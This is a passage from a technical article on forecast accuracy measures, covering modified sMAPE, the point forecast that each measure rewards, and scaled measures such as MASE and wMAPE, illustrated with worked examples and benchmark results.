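Later researchers have nonetheless reused his constants on other kinds of data. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) follows an earlier experiment in applying 0.1 to two demand datasets with values near zero. *Automated lag-selection for multi-step univariate time series forecast using Bayesian Optimization* uses both constants on rainfall in Bangladesh. With these constants, a forecast of 5 millimetres for a month with no rain would score 196%, while the same forecast in inches (0.197)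 would score 66%.

A floor chosen for each series, such as 5% of its average past value, would not depend on the units. But the choice of percentage would also be arbitrary, and the floor would fail for a product with no past sales.

### Modified sMAPE in a benchmark archive

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) adopted Suilin's version in the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, a widely used collection of test data. They call it msMAPE, for modified sMAPE, keep the constants 0.1 and 0.5, and report it beside ordinary sMAPE for a set of standard methods.

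Their tables omit ordinary sMAPE wherever it involves a division by zero, which depends on the forecasts as well as the data. For hourly electricity use, TBATS, a method for data with several seasonal cycles, is the only one of five methods with an ordinary sMAPE, at 40.47%. All five have a modified sMAPE, and on that measure a regression model trained on all the series together did better than TBATS, at 30.00% against 40.15%.

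On data far from zero, the modification makes almost no difference. For the monthly M3 series, the Theta method scores 13.86% under both versions. But on hourly road traffic in San Francisco, the two versions rank three methods differently:

| Method | Mean sMAPE | Mean modified sMAPE | Median sMAPE | Median modified sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBATS | 70.59% | 12.58% | 55.69% | 7.58% |
| Theta | 82.44% | 8.73% | 74.21% | 8.26% |
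| DHR-ARIMA | 92.58% | 11.72% | 86.56% | 10.66% |

TBATS has the lowest mean sMAPE of the three but the highest mean modified sMAPE, almost certainly because of the unit. These data record how much of the time vehicles occupy a stretch of road, as a fraction between 0 and 1, so an actual value and its forecast often add up to less than 0.5. When they do, the denominator of the modified sMAPE is fixed at 0.6, and the term is 333 times the absolute error. Dividing Theta's mean modified sMAPE of 8.73 by 333 gives 0.026, which agrees with the MAE of 0.03 in the archive.

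On this data set, the modified sMAPE is little more than a rescaled MAE. TBATS still has the lowest median under both versions, so its poor mean probably comes from large errors on a minority of roads. If the archive had stored occupancy as a percentage, the floor would have applied much less often, and TBATS might well have come first on the modified mean too.

In the archive's car-parts data, where counts are small, the median modified sMAPE over the 2,674 products is 30.30% for the regression model and 45.45% for Theta. A month scores 181.8% if either the forecast or the actual value is zero and the other is one. Over a horizon of twelve months, two such misses and ten exact forecasts give 30.30%, and three misses and nine exact forecasts give 45.45%. For a typical product, the score therefore seems to reflect little more than the number of months with this kind of miss.

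### Smyl's proposal and Kolassa's reply

Slawek Smyl, whose method won the M4 competition, proposed another repair in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (2025), part of *Foresight*'s special feature on symmetric MAPE. The measure is meant to handle both large values and intermittent series, provided that neither the actual values nor the forecasts are negative. This condition avoids the problem of opposite signs by excluding the data that cause it. However, a version that scores each period separately must still either depend on units or give forecasts of 1 and 1,000 the same score when sales are zero.

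Smyl also abbreviates the measure to msMAPE, the label Godahewa and colleagues gave to Suilin's version four years earlier. An msMAPE score therefore needs to be reported with its formula.

*Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, calls for simulations of how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations. This is good advice for measures with built-in constants, because a constant that is harmless on one data set can dominate the score on another. For Suilin's version, scoring the same forecasts in grams and then in kilograms would be enough to reveal the problem.

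### Bounds in place of a constant

Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios (2025), in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, avoid a fixed constant by using a lower and an upper bound for each series. Their loss is for training models rather than reporting results, and it builds on a different measure, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE). MAAPE averages

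arctan |(y − f) / y|

The arctangent turns a ratio between zero and infinity into an angle between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The error is no longer infinite when the actual value is zero, but every nonzero forecast then scores π/2, just as it scores 200% under sMAPE.

They square the ratio, which makes the loss smooth around an exact forecast, and then measure it from both ends of the range. With L as the lower bound and U as the upper bound, each term is

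arctan(((y − f) / (y − L))²) + arctan(((y − f) / (U − y))²)

SMASPE is the average of these terms. "Symmetric" here means the loss behaves the same way at the bottom and top of the range, which is neither exchange symmetry nor sign symmetry. The first part is sensitive to small errors near the lower bound, and the second to small errors near the upper bound.

The bounds can be tight, at the lowest and highest values of the series, or loose, with a margin added at each end. On series C the tight bounds are 0 and 2, and a margin of 10% of the range moves them to −0.2 and 2.2. For an actual value of zero, the loss is:

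| Forecast | Tight bounds | Loose bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.25 |

The 0/0 case and the jump both return when the bounds are tight, but not when they are loose. Because the bounds are converted along with the data, the loss is the same in grams and kilograms, and even in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

However, somebody has to choose the bounds, and the loss depends heavily on them. If series C had one week with sales of 200, the loose bounds would be −20 and 220, and a forecast of 1 for an actual value of zero would have a loss of 0.003 instead of 1.73. Vanegas Arias and colleagues warn that if the bounds are too loose, the loss no longer reflects differences in scale, which were the reason for using relative errors.

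They tested the loss on 6,000 series of weekly product sales, holding out the last 8 of 103 weeks. With ARIMA, a classical method, training on loose SMASPE gave an MAE of 208, while training on squared errors gave 43 million because some forecasts became extremely large. With Holt-Winters smoothing, the two losses performed about equally, with MAEs of 232 and 231, but SMASPE with tight bounds gave 179,000. In a second test, a neural network forecast solar power three days ahead, and loose SMASPE gave an MAE of 0.107, against 0.179 for squared errors and 0.185 for MAAPE. Neither test included sMAPE or Suilin's version as a training loss, so it is still unclear whether the bounds improve on a simple floor.

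## Which forecast each measure rewards

The best point forecast often differs between error measures, even when the forecaster's beliefs about the future are the same. Under any measure, the best forecast is the number with the lowest expected error, which is the average of its errors across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities she gives them. For example, on a Wikipedia page that often has no visits, a forecast of zero can have a lower sMAPE than a sincere estimate of the traffic.

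*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) sets out the general theory. Kolassa applied it to the M4 forecasting competition in a short commentary, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

### Mean, median and weighted median

For an uncertain outcome Y and a forecast f, the expected squared error is

E(Y − f)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − f)²

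The forecaster can only change the second term, which is zero when f is the mean. The mean is also the best forecast for RMSE if the square root is taken after all the averaging. If researchers instead average the RMSEs of separate series, the mean is no longer exactly the best forecast. With a one-step horizon, each series' RMSE is an absolute error, so the best forecast is the same as for MAE. As the number of steps grows, the best forecast approaches the mean.

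Raising f by a small amount d increases the absolute error by d if the outcome falls below f and reduces it by d if the outcome falls above. Raising f therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and the best forecast is the median. Sometimes a range of numbers splits the probability in half. On series C, for example, every constant forecast from 0 to 1 is a median, so P and Q have the same MAE there.

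MAPE divides each error by the actual value y, so raising the forecast f by d changes the percentage error by an amount proportional to d/y, and small outcomes count for more. The best forecast is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by 1/y and rescaling the results to add up to 1. It is never higher than the ordinary median. Dividing by the forecast instead makes the weights proportional to y, which moves the best forecast up.

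### Forecasting a die

Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin illustrated this in 2011 with a fair six-sided die. A forecaster has to give the same number before every roll. These are the expected scores:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.83 | 52% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 61% | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 71% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 81% | 46.2% |
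| 5 | 2.27 | 1.83 | 110% | 51.6% |

For a roll of a fair six-sided die, the best forecast is 3.5 under RMSE, anything from 3 to 4 under MAE, 2 under MAPE and 4 under sMAPE. MAPE weights each absolute error by 1/y, where y is the number rolled, so the weights for 1 to 6 are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.17. They add up to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at 2, which is why 2 is the best forecast. Most of the error of higher forecasts comes from rolls of one, where a forecast of 3.5 has an error of 250%.

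SAS's *Tumbling dice* (2011), a blog post about the experiment, lists three other variants of the percentage error that Kolassa and Martin examined, and none makes 3.5 the best forecast. Capping each percentage error at 100% makes 3 the best forecast. Dividing the error by the larger of the forecast and the actual value makes it 4, and dividing by the forecast makes it 5.

The post treats 3.5 as the right answer because it is the long-run average, and calls the other forecasts biased. That is the right standard for a manager who has to supply the total of many rolls. Someone who wants to be as close as possible on a typical roll has no reason to prefer 3.5 to 3 or 4. It is hard to think of anyone who needs a forecast of 2, but a manager who pays a bonus for low MAPE rewards that forecast. *Error measures* warns that a statistically minded forecaster might cut every number from the software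 by 10%.

### The best forecast under sMAPE

The weights for sMAPE depend on the forecast as well as the outcome. Suppose all outcomes are positive. Raising f by a small amount d changes the sMAPE term by about

400 d × y / (y + f)²

upwards if the outcome y is below f and downwards if it is above. For a continuous outcome with probability density p(y), the best f must therefore satisfy

∫ y / (y + f)² p(y) dy over y < f = ∫ y / (y + f)² p(y) dy over y > f

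There is no general shortcut to the solution, because changing f changes all the weights. An outcome equal to the forecast has the largest weight, and an outcome ten times as large or a tenth as large has about a third of that weight. If all plausible outcomes are close to the forecast, the weights are nearly equal and the best forecast is close to the median.

For the die, the weights at f = 3.5 add up to 0.187 for the three faces below the forecast and 0.207 for the three above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected sMAPE until f reaches 4.

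It is no accident that the best forecast is a face of the die. Suppose the outcome can only take separate positive values, each with probability p_y. Between two neighbouring values, the slope of the expected sMAPE is

D(f) = 400 × [Σ p_y y / (y + f)² for y < f − Σ p_y y / (y + f)² for y > f]

and the slope of D is

D′(f) = 800 × [Σ p_y y / (y + f)³ for y > f − Σ p_y y / (y + f)³ for y < f]

At a stationary point D is zero, so its two sums are equal. Each term in D′ is the matching term in D multiplied by −2 and divided by another y + f. That divisor is more than 2f for outcomes above the forecast and less than 2f for those below, so dividing by it shrinks the sum for the higher outcomes more. D′ is therefore negative, and the stationary point is a maximum. The expected score can therefore be lowest only at one of the possible outcomes.

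This is why the geometric mean was the worst choice between 50 and 200 in the earlier example of combining two forecasts. The same argument shows that when continuous outcomes fall into two clusters with a gap between them, the best forecast never lies in the gap.

Kolassa lists among the shortcomings of sMAPE that if the actual values are counts, the best forecast is always a whole number. This holds even when some counts are zero, since every forecast above zero scores 200% on them. A forecaster who knows the probabilities can always find a whole number that does at least as well as a given fraction, but it is not always the nearest one. The winner of the Wikipedia contest rounded his final forecasts.

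### Skewed outcomes

The best forecast varies most between measures when the outcomes are skewed, as sales, prices and rainfall often are. On series B, whose values of 40, 50, 50 and 60 are symmetric and fairly close together, the best constant forecast is 50 under all four measures. For a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the median is also 100 and the best forecast under MAPE is about 99.

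Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, uses a lognormal distribution, meaning one in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed. If the logarithm has mean μ and variance σ², the best forecasts have simple formulas:

- squared error: e^(μ + σ²/2), the mean
- absolute error: e^μ, the median
- MAPE: e^(μ − σ²)

The best forecast for sMAPE is also e^μ, because the sMAPE term depends only on the absolute log ratio between forecast and outcome, and the logarithms of the outcomes here are spread symmetrically around μ, with most of them near the centre. The best forecast is the same when the absolute log ratio itself is the error measure.

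With μ = 1 and σ = 1, which roughly matches the example in the post, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.48 (mean) | 5.87 | 3.43 | 197% | 76.6% |
| 2.72 (median) | 6.13 | 3.06 | 113% | 69.9% |
| 1 (best for MAPE) | 6.83 | 3.60 | 68% | 94.1% |

Each row shows a forecast made with perfect knowledge of the distribution. No forecast can have the lowest score on all the measures, because the expected RMSE is lowest only at 4.48 and the expected MAE only at 2.72. Squaring the percentage errors before averaging would lower the best forecast further, to 0.61.

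Rostami-Tabar says the best forecast under MAPE is close to the mode, the most likely value, when the distribution is skewed. The two are identical for the lognormal, but not in general. For example, if the density is y × e^(−y), the mode is 1 and the best forecast under MAPE is 0.69.

### Products that rarely sell

If a product sells either m units in a week or none, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is m when fewer than half the weeks are without sales, and zero when more than half are. A forecast of zero scores 200% in weeks with sales and 0% in the rest, if 0/0 is counted as zero. Its expected sMAPE is therefore 200(1 − z)%, where z is the share of weeks without sales. A forecast of m scores 200% in weeks without sales and 0% in the rest, so its expected sMAPE is 200z%. Any other forecast also scores 200% in weeks without sales, and does worse than m in the rest.

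With m = 10 and 60% of weeks without sales, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.32 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 (mean) | 4.90 | 4.8 | 154% |
| 10 | 7.75 | 6 | 120% |

Replacing sMAPE with MAE does not solve the problem for such products. If more than half the weeks have no sales, the median is zero, so a forecast of zero minimizes MAE. A shop that picks its method by MAE would also end up with empty shelves, although customers want 208 units a year. The mean has the highest sMAPE in the table, almost twice that of the zero forecast. If the evaluator instead drops the 0/0 terms from sMAPE, a forecast of zero always scores 200% and m is the best forecast however rarely the product sells, which would leave the shop with far too much stock.

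The handling of zeros also affects which forecast is best under MAPE, and Kolassa (2023) stresses how large the effect is in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*. For this product, m is the best forecast if the software skips weeks without sales, because only weeks with sales are then scored. If the software keeps the weeks without sales, counting any nonzero forecast as an infinite error and 0/0 as zero, only a forecast of zero has a finite score.

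When the size of a sale varies, zero can win on sMAPE even if sales occur in most weeks. Let s be the lowest average sMAPE that a constant forecast can reach in the weeks with sales. Zero is the best forecast if

z > (200 − s) / (400 − s)

Suppose that in weeks with sales, the number of units sold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Then s, the lowest average sMAPE that a constant positive forecast can achieve in those weeks, is 46.2%, and a forecast of zero has the lowest sMAPE overall once more than about 43.5% of weeks have no sales. If 45% of weeks have no sales, the best forecast is 1.9 under squared error, 1 under MAE and 0 under sMAPE.

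Forecasters often model slow sales with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent purchases arriving at a steady average rate. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, shows simulated Poisson series with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The best forecast under MAE is zero for all three, although one product sells twelve times as fast as another. Working out the best forecast under sMAPE as well, with 0/0 counted as zero, gives a less regular pattern:

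| Average sales | Best for squared error | Best for MAE | Best for sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The best forecast switches from 0 to 1 when average sales reach 0.69 under MAE and about 0.76 under sMAPE. For a product that sells 1.5 units on average, the best forecast is 2 under sMAPE, which is a third too high, and 1 under MAE, which is a third too low. A shop with 100 such products would order 200 units under sMAPE and 100 under MAE, with expected sales of 150. Whether sMAPE pushes forecasts up or down depends on where the average falls between two whole numbers, which makes the effect difficult to correct afterwards.

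This problem gets worse when forecasts are added up, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means, but the median of a total need not be the sum of the medians. If 100 products each sell one unit a week with probability 0.3, the best forecast for each under MAE is zero, while the best forecast for the whole shop is 30. Retailers usually want the product forecasts to add up to the shop forecast. In *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*, Kolassa applies the argument about best forecasts to this setting and points out that MAE and squared error have the same best forecast only if the distribution is symmetric. A retailer who wants forecasts that add up and are also best at each level should therefore use squared error.

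### Training on one measure and scoring on another

Most methods learn by minimizing an error measure on past data, and this training loss determines which summary of the future they estimate. A regression that minimizes squared errors estimates the mean, so it is at a disadvantage when evaluated by MAE or sMAPE, even if its estimate is perfect. In the lognormal example, the perfect forecast of the mean has an MAE 12% higher than the perfect forecast of the median, and an sMAPE almost 10% higher.

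The disadvantage can be so large that a forecaster who knows nothing wins. Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset over 100,000 days. Each value was the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance, σ², that changed from day to day. A "statistician" knew σ² each day and forecast it, since it is the mean of that day's value. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

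| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Average error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on MAE because the median is 0.455σ² and the statistician's forecasts are more than twice that. The optimist wins when the evaluator divides the error by the forecast. The forecaster in the last row has the statistician's knowledge but also knows the measure and adjusts the forecast to it. This forecaster has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every column.

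MAPE has no best forecast in this example, because a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected score. A forecast of 0.0000000001 scored 100%, while the pessimist scored about 1.4 million percent and the statistician about 26 million percent. The best forecast under sMAPE, which was not part of the simulation, is roughly 0.7σ², between the median and the mean.

The same thing happened in a contest to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. The contest used a score called TADDA, which is the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong direction of change. A model that always predicted no change had the best average score, and the organizers concluded that the score seemed to favour this model too much. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains the result by working out the best forecast under TADDA, and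 finds that models designed to minimize squared error are especially likely to lose to a forecast of no change. The more elaborate models may therefore have learned something about conflict even though they scored worse.

One way to remove the mismatch is to train on the scoring measure, or on another measure with the same best forecast. Rostami-Tabar recommends training with squared error when the evaluation uses RMSE, and with absolute error when it uses MAE or MASE. A model that produces a probability distribution needs no retraining, because the forecaster can use the distribution's mean for RMSE and its median for MAE.

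Taking logarithms also changes the target. If the logarithms are symmetrically distributed, a model that predicts the mean of ln y gives the median of y when its forecast is converted back. The median suits MAE and sMAPE. For RMSE, if the data are lognormal, the forecaster has to multiply the result by e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 when σ = 1.

For any distribution, the median is the best forecast under the log difference, Suilin's other training loss in *How it works*, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes. Suilin considered this loss close enough to sMAPE for training. That is reasonable for pages with plenty of visits whose logarithms are roughly symmetric, but less reliable for very quiet pages. If a page's daily visits followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the loss would train the network towards a forecast of 1, although 2 has a lower expected sMAPE.

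How much this matters in practice is less certain. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, tested whether a mismatch between training loss and score harms a method's performance and whether the choice of measure changes the rankings. It found only small discrepancies between measures. Small differences are expected when the uncertainty is modest and roughly symmetric, because the mean and the median are then close together. Methods also make errors unrelated to the choice between mean and median, and these can easily be larger. For slow-selling products, though, the best forecasts under different measures can be as far apart as zero and one, so the choice can still matter there even if average rankings barely change.

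### Announcing the measure beforehand

Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it with "some" measure is not meaningful. The organizer of a test should either announce the measure before the forecasts are made or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean or the median. If the organizer asks for a summary, the measure has to be consistent with it, meaning that no other forecast has a lower expected score. Squared error is consistent with the mean and absolute error with the median.

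Many contest organizers use several measures at once. Gneiting accepts this if all the measures are consistent with the same summary. Otherwise, a contest should let participants submit a different forecast for each measure. When one set of forecasts is ranked by RMSE, MAE and sMAPE together, as in many studies, the ranking partly reflects how each method happens to compromise between the measures.

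Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. He calls minimizing both at once an "impossible task". He is right in principle, but the conflict was probably small. If the uncertainty about a county's population has a standard deviation of 3%, the best estimates under the two measures differ by about 0.1%. The conflict is far more serious for a shop forecasting sales of thousands of slow-selling products.

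Announcing the measure encourages forecasters to adjust their numbers to it. This tests the measure, though it can look like cheating. If the resulting forecasts are too low to be useful, the organizer has chosen the wrong measure, and keeping it secret would only reward whoever guessed it. Absolute percentage errors reward forecasts that are too low, yet businesses have often used them. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents did so.

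Some researchers summarize the scores by a median, or by a trimmed mean that discards the largest ones. Gneiting sees no easy way to work out which forecast such a summary favours.

Kolassa advises anyone who has to report MAE, MAPE or a scaled MAE for count data to report the bias as well. If a product sells 0.6 units on average, a forecast of zero has a mean error of 0.6, which makes the bias obvious. He prefers MSE or a scaled RMSE for choosing a point forecast.

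Both Kolassa and Gneiting would rather have forecasters publish a full probability distribution. Kolassa's slides compare two sales distributions that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, so the best point forecast for either is 0.4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. But the chance of selling more than three units is 0.08% under one, a Poisson distribution, and 2.6% under the other, a negative binomial. A shop deciding how much spare stock to hold needs to know which distribution it faces, and it can't learn that from the mean or the median.

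## Scaled errors and volume-weighted percentages

MAPE and sMAPE divide each error by values from the same step, so one value near zero can dominate an average. The main alternative is to divide all of a series' errors by a single number. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) use a measure of how much the series changed from period to period in the past. The weighted mean absolute percentage error (wMAPE, also called WAPE) uses the total of the actual values.

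### How to calculate them

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so its past one-step errors are the changes from one period to the next. If y₁ to y_T are the values up to the forecast origin, the average size of these changes is

d = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |y_T − y_{T−1}|) / (T − 1)

and

MASE = MAE / d

For seasonal data, the divisor is the seasonal naive forecast's MAE on past data. This is the average of |y_t − y_{t−m}|, where m is the number of periods in a season, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern.

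RMSSE uses squares in both places. With q as the average of the squared past changes,

RMSSE = √(MSE / q)

Suppose the last five values of series B before the origin were 45, 55, 50, 35 and 45. The absolute changes between them are 10, 5, 15 and 10, so d is 10 and q is 112.5. P has an MAE of 7.5 and an MSE of 75 on this series, which gives a MASE of 0.75 and an RMSSE of 0.82. Q has a MASE of 0.5 and an RMSSE of 0.67.

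The third measure needs no past data:

wMAPE = 100 × (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / (y₁ + … + yₙ)

On series B, that is 30 / 200 = 15% for P and 20 / 200 = 10% for Q. *Error measures* also describes the formula as the MAE divided by the average actual value and, if all actual values are positive, as an average of the absolute percentage errors weighted by the actual values. P's worst percentage error on series B, 37.5% at step 2, gets the smallest weight because only 40 units were sold.

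### Why MASE and wMAPE disagree on P and Q

Let the past naive errors be 25 for series A, 10 for series B and 1 for series C.

| | Series A | Series B | Series C | Mean of the three | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: MASE | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.833 | – |
| Q: MASE | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.817 | – |
| P: wMAPE | 2.4% | 15.0% | 100% | 39.1% | 3.1% |
| Q: wMAPE | 2.9% | 10.0% | 100% | 37.6% | 3.3% |

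Q has the lower mean MASE, but P has the lower pooled wMAPE. P's MAE is 5 units lower on series A, Q's is 2.5 units lower on series B, and they tie on series C. Pooled wMAPE counts every unit of error equally, so P's advantage on A outweighs Q's on B. MASE divides the 5 units by 25 and the 2.5 units by 10, giving 0.2 and 0.25, so Q's advantage is larger after scaling.

The ranking depends on whether a unit of error counts the same in every series, not on the use of percentages, since averaging the three series' wMAPEs also puts Q ahead. AutoGluon accordingly suggests scaled measures for users who care equally about all series. Hewamalage and colleagues use "WAPE" for a single series and "normalised deviation" for the pooled version, but in a paper that reports only "WAPE", the term could refer to either.

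RMSSE can reverse the order again. If every past change had size 25 on series A and 1 on series C, the mean RMSSE would be 0.93 for P and 1.09 for Q. Q would score worse mainly because squaring gives more weight to its errors of 40 and 60 on series A.

### Accumulating over steps 1 to h

The divisors of MASE and RMSSE stay fixed along the horizon, so

cMASE(h) = cMAE(h) / d

cRMSSE(h) = cRMSE(h) / √q

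The curves have the same shape as those for MAE and RMSE and follow the same updating rules. For many series, the score at each h is the average of cMASE(h) or cRMSSE(h) across series.

The denominator of wMAPE grows with the horizon:

cwMAPE(h) = 100 × (|e₁| + … + |eₕ|) / (y₁ + … + yₕ)

This requires two running totals, one for the errors and one for the actual values. Averaging the wMAPEs of the separate steps would give a different number, because each step would then count equally regardless of its volume. The difference between the measures is clearest on series C, where the actual values are 0, 2, 0 and 1:

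| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: cMASE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Q: cMASE | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| P: cwMAPE | infinite | 100% | 150% | 100% |
| Q: cwMAPE | undefined | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P's cwMAPE rises to 150% at step 3 because that step adds an error but no sales. Pooling the three series avoids the division by zero. At step 1, P's errors sum to 16 and the actual values sum to 1,050, which gives 1.5%.

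### Hyndman and Koehler's three series

Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and called it the best available measure. They scored four simple methods on three series: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method. Each series has a feature that makes some older measures infinite or undefined:

- The lubricant sales discussed earlier contain zeros, so percentage errors divide by zero.
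- The monthly log returns on Walt Disney stock contain both zeros and negative values.
- Series N0472 from the M3 competition has consecutive values that are equal. The naive forecast is then exactly right, and any measure that divides by its error at the same step fails.

MASE was the only measure in their comparison that worked for all three series. They stress that such series are not unusual.

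MASE can still be computed because d is zero only if the history never changes. It also depends only on differences between values, so the position of zero doesn't matter. If 1,000 were added to every value and forecast on series B, P's MASE would still be 0.75, but its wMAPE would drop from 15% to 0.7%. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes wMAPE but not MASE. The three examples make a good case that MASE can be computed for almost any series, but they don't show that it picks useful forecasts. On the lubricant data, MASE ranked a forecast of zero first.

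Hyndman and Koehler took the divisor from past data so that even a single forecast error could be scaled. Dividing by a benchmark's MAE over the test period requires several forecasts on the same series, so it can't measure accuracy at a single step. The past data also usually cover a longer period than the test data, so their average change is steadier and less likely to be zero.

*Error measures* reports that many forecasters nevertheless scale by naive errors from the test period, and it calls the result defensible but not MASE as its inventors defined it. This choice of divisor can change a ranking. Over the four test steps, the actual values change by an average of 20 on series A, 10 on series B and 1.67 on series C. With these divisors, P and Q tie at 0.817.

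A fixed divisor also prevents a test's design from affecting the scale. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) evaluates forecasting models on altered copies of real series. It computes the divisor from the original history, because an alteration that makes the history more variable would otherwise lower the score even if the forecasts were no better.

### Scores above 1

A MASE above 1 means the forecasts' average error was larger than the naive forecast's average one-step error in the past. Forecasting twelve steps ahead is normally harder than forecasting one step ahead, so a MASE above 1 does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better over the same test period.

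A random walk shows how large this effect can be. Each change in the series is independent of everything before it and averages zero. No method can beat the naive forecast on such a series. Its error k steps ahead is the sum of k changes, and if the changes are normally distributed, the average size of that error is √k times that of one change. The best possible forecast therefore has an expected MASE of about 2 at step 4 and 3.5 at step 12, and a cMASE(12) of about 2.4.

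Steady growth has a similar effect on the naive forecast. If a yearly series rises by the same amount every year, the naive forecast is too low by one year's rise at step 1 and by six years' rise at step 6, so its cMASE(6) is 3.5.

High MASEs are common in published tests, especially on yearly data. *Error measures* cites competitive methods with MASEs of 1.38 on monthly series, 1.43 on quarterly series and 2.28 on yearly series. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the exponential smoothing method ETS has a MASE of 3.25 on the yearly series of the M4 competition and 0.96 on the monthly ones. The seasonal naive forecast scores 4.56 and 1.30 on the same data, so the mean score of ETS is about 29% lower on the yearly series and 27% lower on the monthly ones. Its high yearly MASE therefore does not mean that ETS is poor at yearly forecasting.

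Hewamalage and colleagues recommend dividing by past naive errors over the same horizon as the forecasts, which would make 1 a fairer threshold. They concede that this is more complicated to implement and may be harder to interpret. It is easier to report the benchmark's MASE alongside the model's. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), a study of monthly series, notes that even the seasonal naive forecast's MASE need not be 1, because MASE compares that forecast's errors in the test period with its errors in the past.

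### Franses's statistical argument

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports MASE because the measure works with the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard check on whether a difference in accuracy between two methods could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between the two methods' losses (such as absolute errors) at each date and divides the average difference by its estimated standard deviation. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution in large samples. This requires the losses to have a finite mean and variance.

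If the absolute errors have finite variance, dividing them all by the same number keeps it finite, but dividing by an actual value or a naive error that can come arbitrarily close to zero can make it infinite.

Franses checked the argument by simulation. The series was the sum of two random inputs and noise, and each of the two competing models used only one input. He made 1,000 one-step forecasts with each model, computed the test statistic, and repeated this 10,000 times. The statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but not for percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors or errors relative to the naive forecast.

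The simulated series were centred on zero, which is the worst case for percentages, so the problem would be much smaller for sales in the thousands. His symmetric percentage error also uses the 1993 denominator, |y + f|. The version with |y| + |f| is bounded, so its variance is always finite and this objection does not apply. The argument also does not favour MASE over MAE, because on a single series the divisor cancels out and the two give the same test result.

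### When the divisor is too small or out of date

Across many series, a very small divisor can cause the same problem as a very small actual value. Suppose series C had 100 past values, all zero except for a single sale of one unit somewhere in the middle. Only two of the 99 changes would be nonzero, so d would be 0.02. Both methods' MASE on series C would rise from 0.75 to 37.1, and this series would make up more than 95% of each method's total.

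If the past values are all equal, d is zero and MASE is undefined. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a neural forecasting model, leaves such cases undefined instead of adding a small constant, so the average omits some series. Hewamalage and colleagues consider completely flat histories rare, though possible for short series with many zeros. Nearly flat histories are harder to deal with because MASE still has a value, but the small d can make it very large. Taking the median across series limits their influence. Davydenko and Fildes prefer the geometric mean of the ratios of the forecast's errors to a benchmark's errors.

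Short histories make the divisor imprecise. In one simulated process in *Foundation or Formula?*, a history of 24 values gave only 12 seasonal differences, and the seasonal divisor's standard deviation was 33% of its mean. With 200 values, it fell to 9%. For another process, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length, so a longer history does not always help. A divisor that is a third too low raises the MASE by half, but two methods on the same series share the divisor, so the ratio of their scores doesn't change.

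The past can also be a poor guide to the test period. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example in which the level of a series shifts at the forecast origin. The model's MASE is above 1, even though its MAE over the test period is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. As with short histories, the shift changes how much the series counts in an average over many series, but not which method scores best on it.

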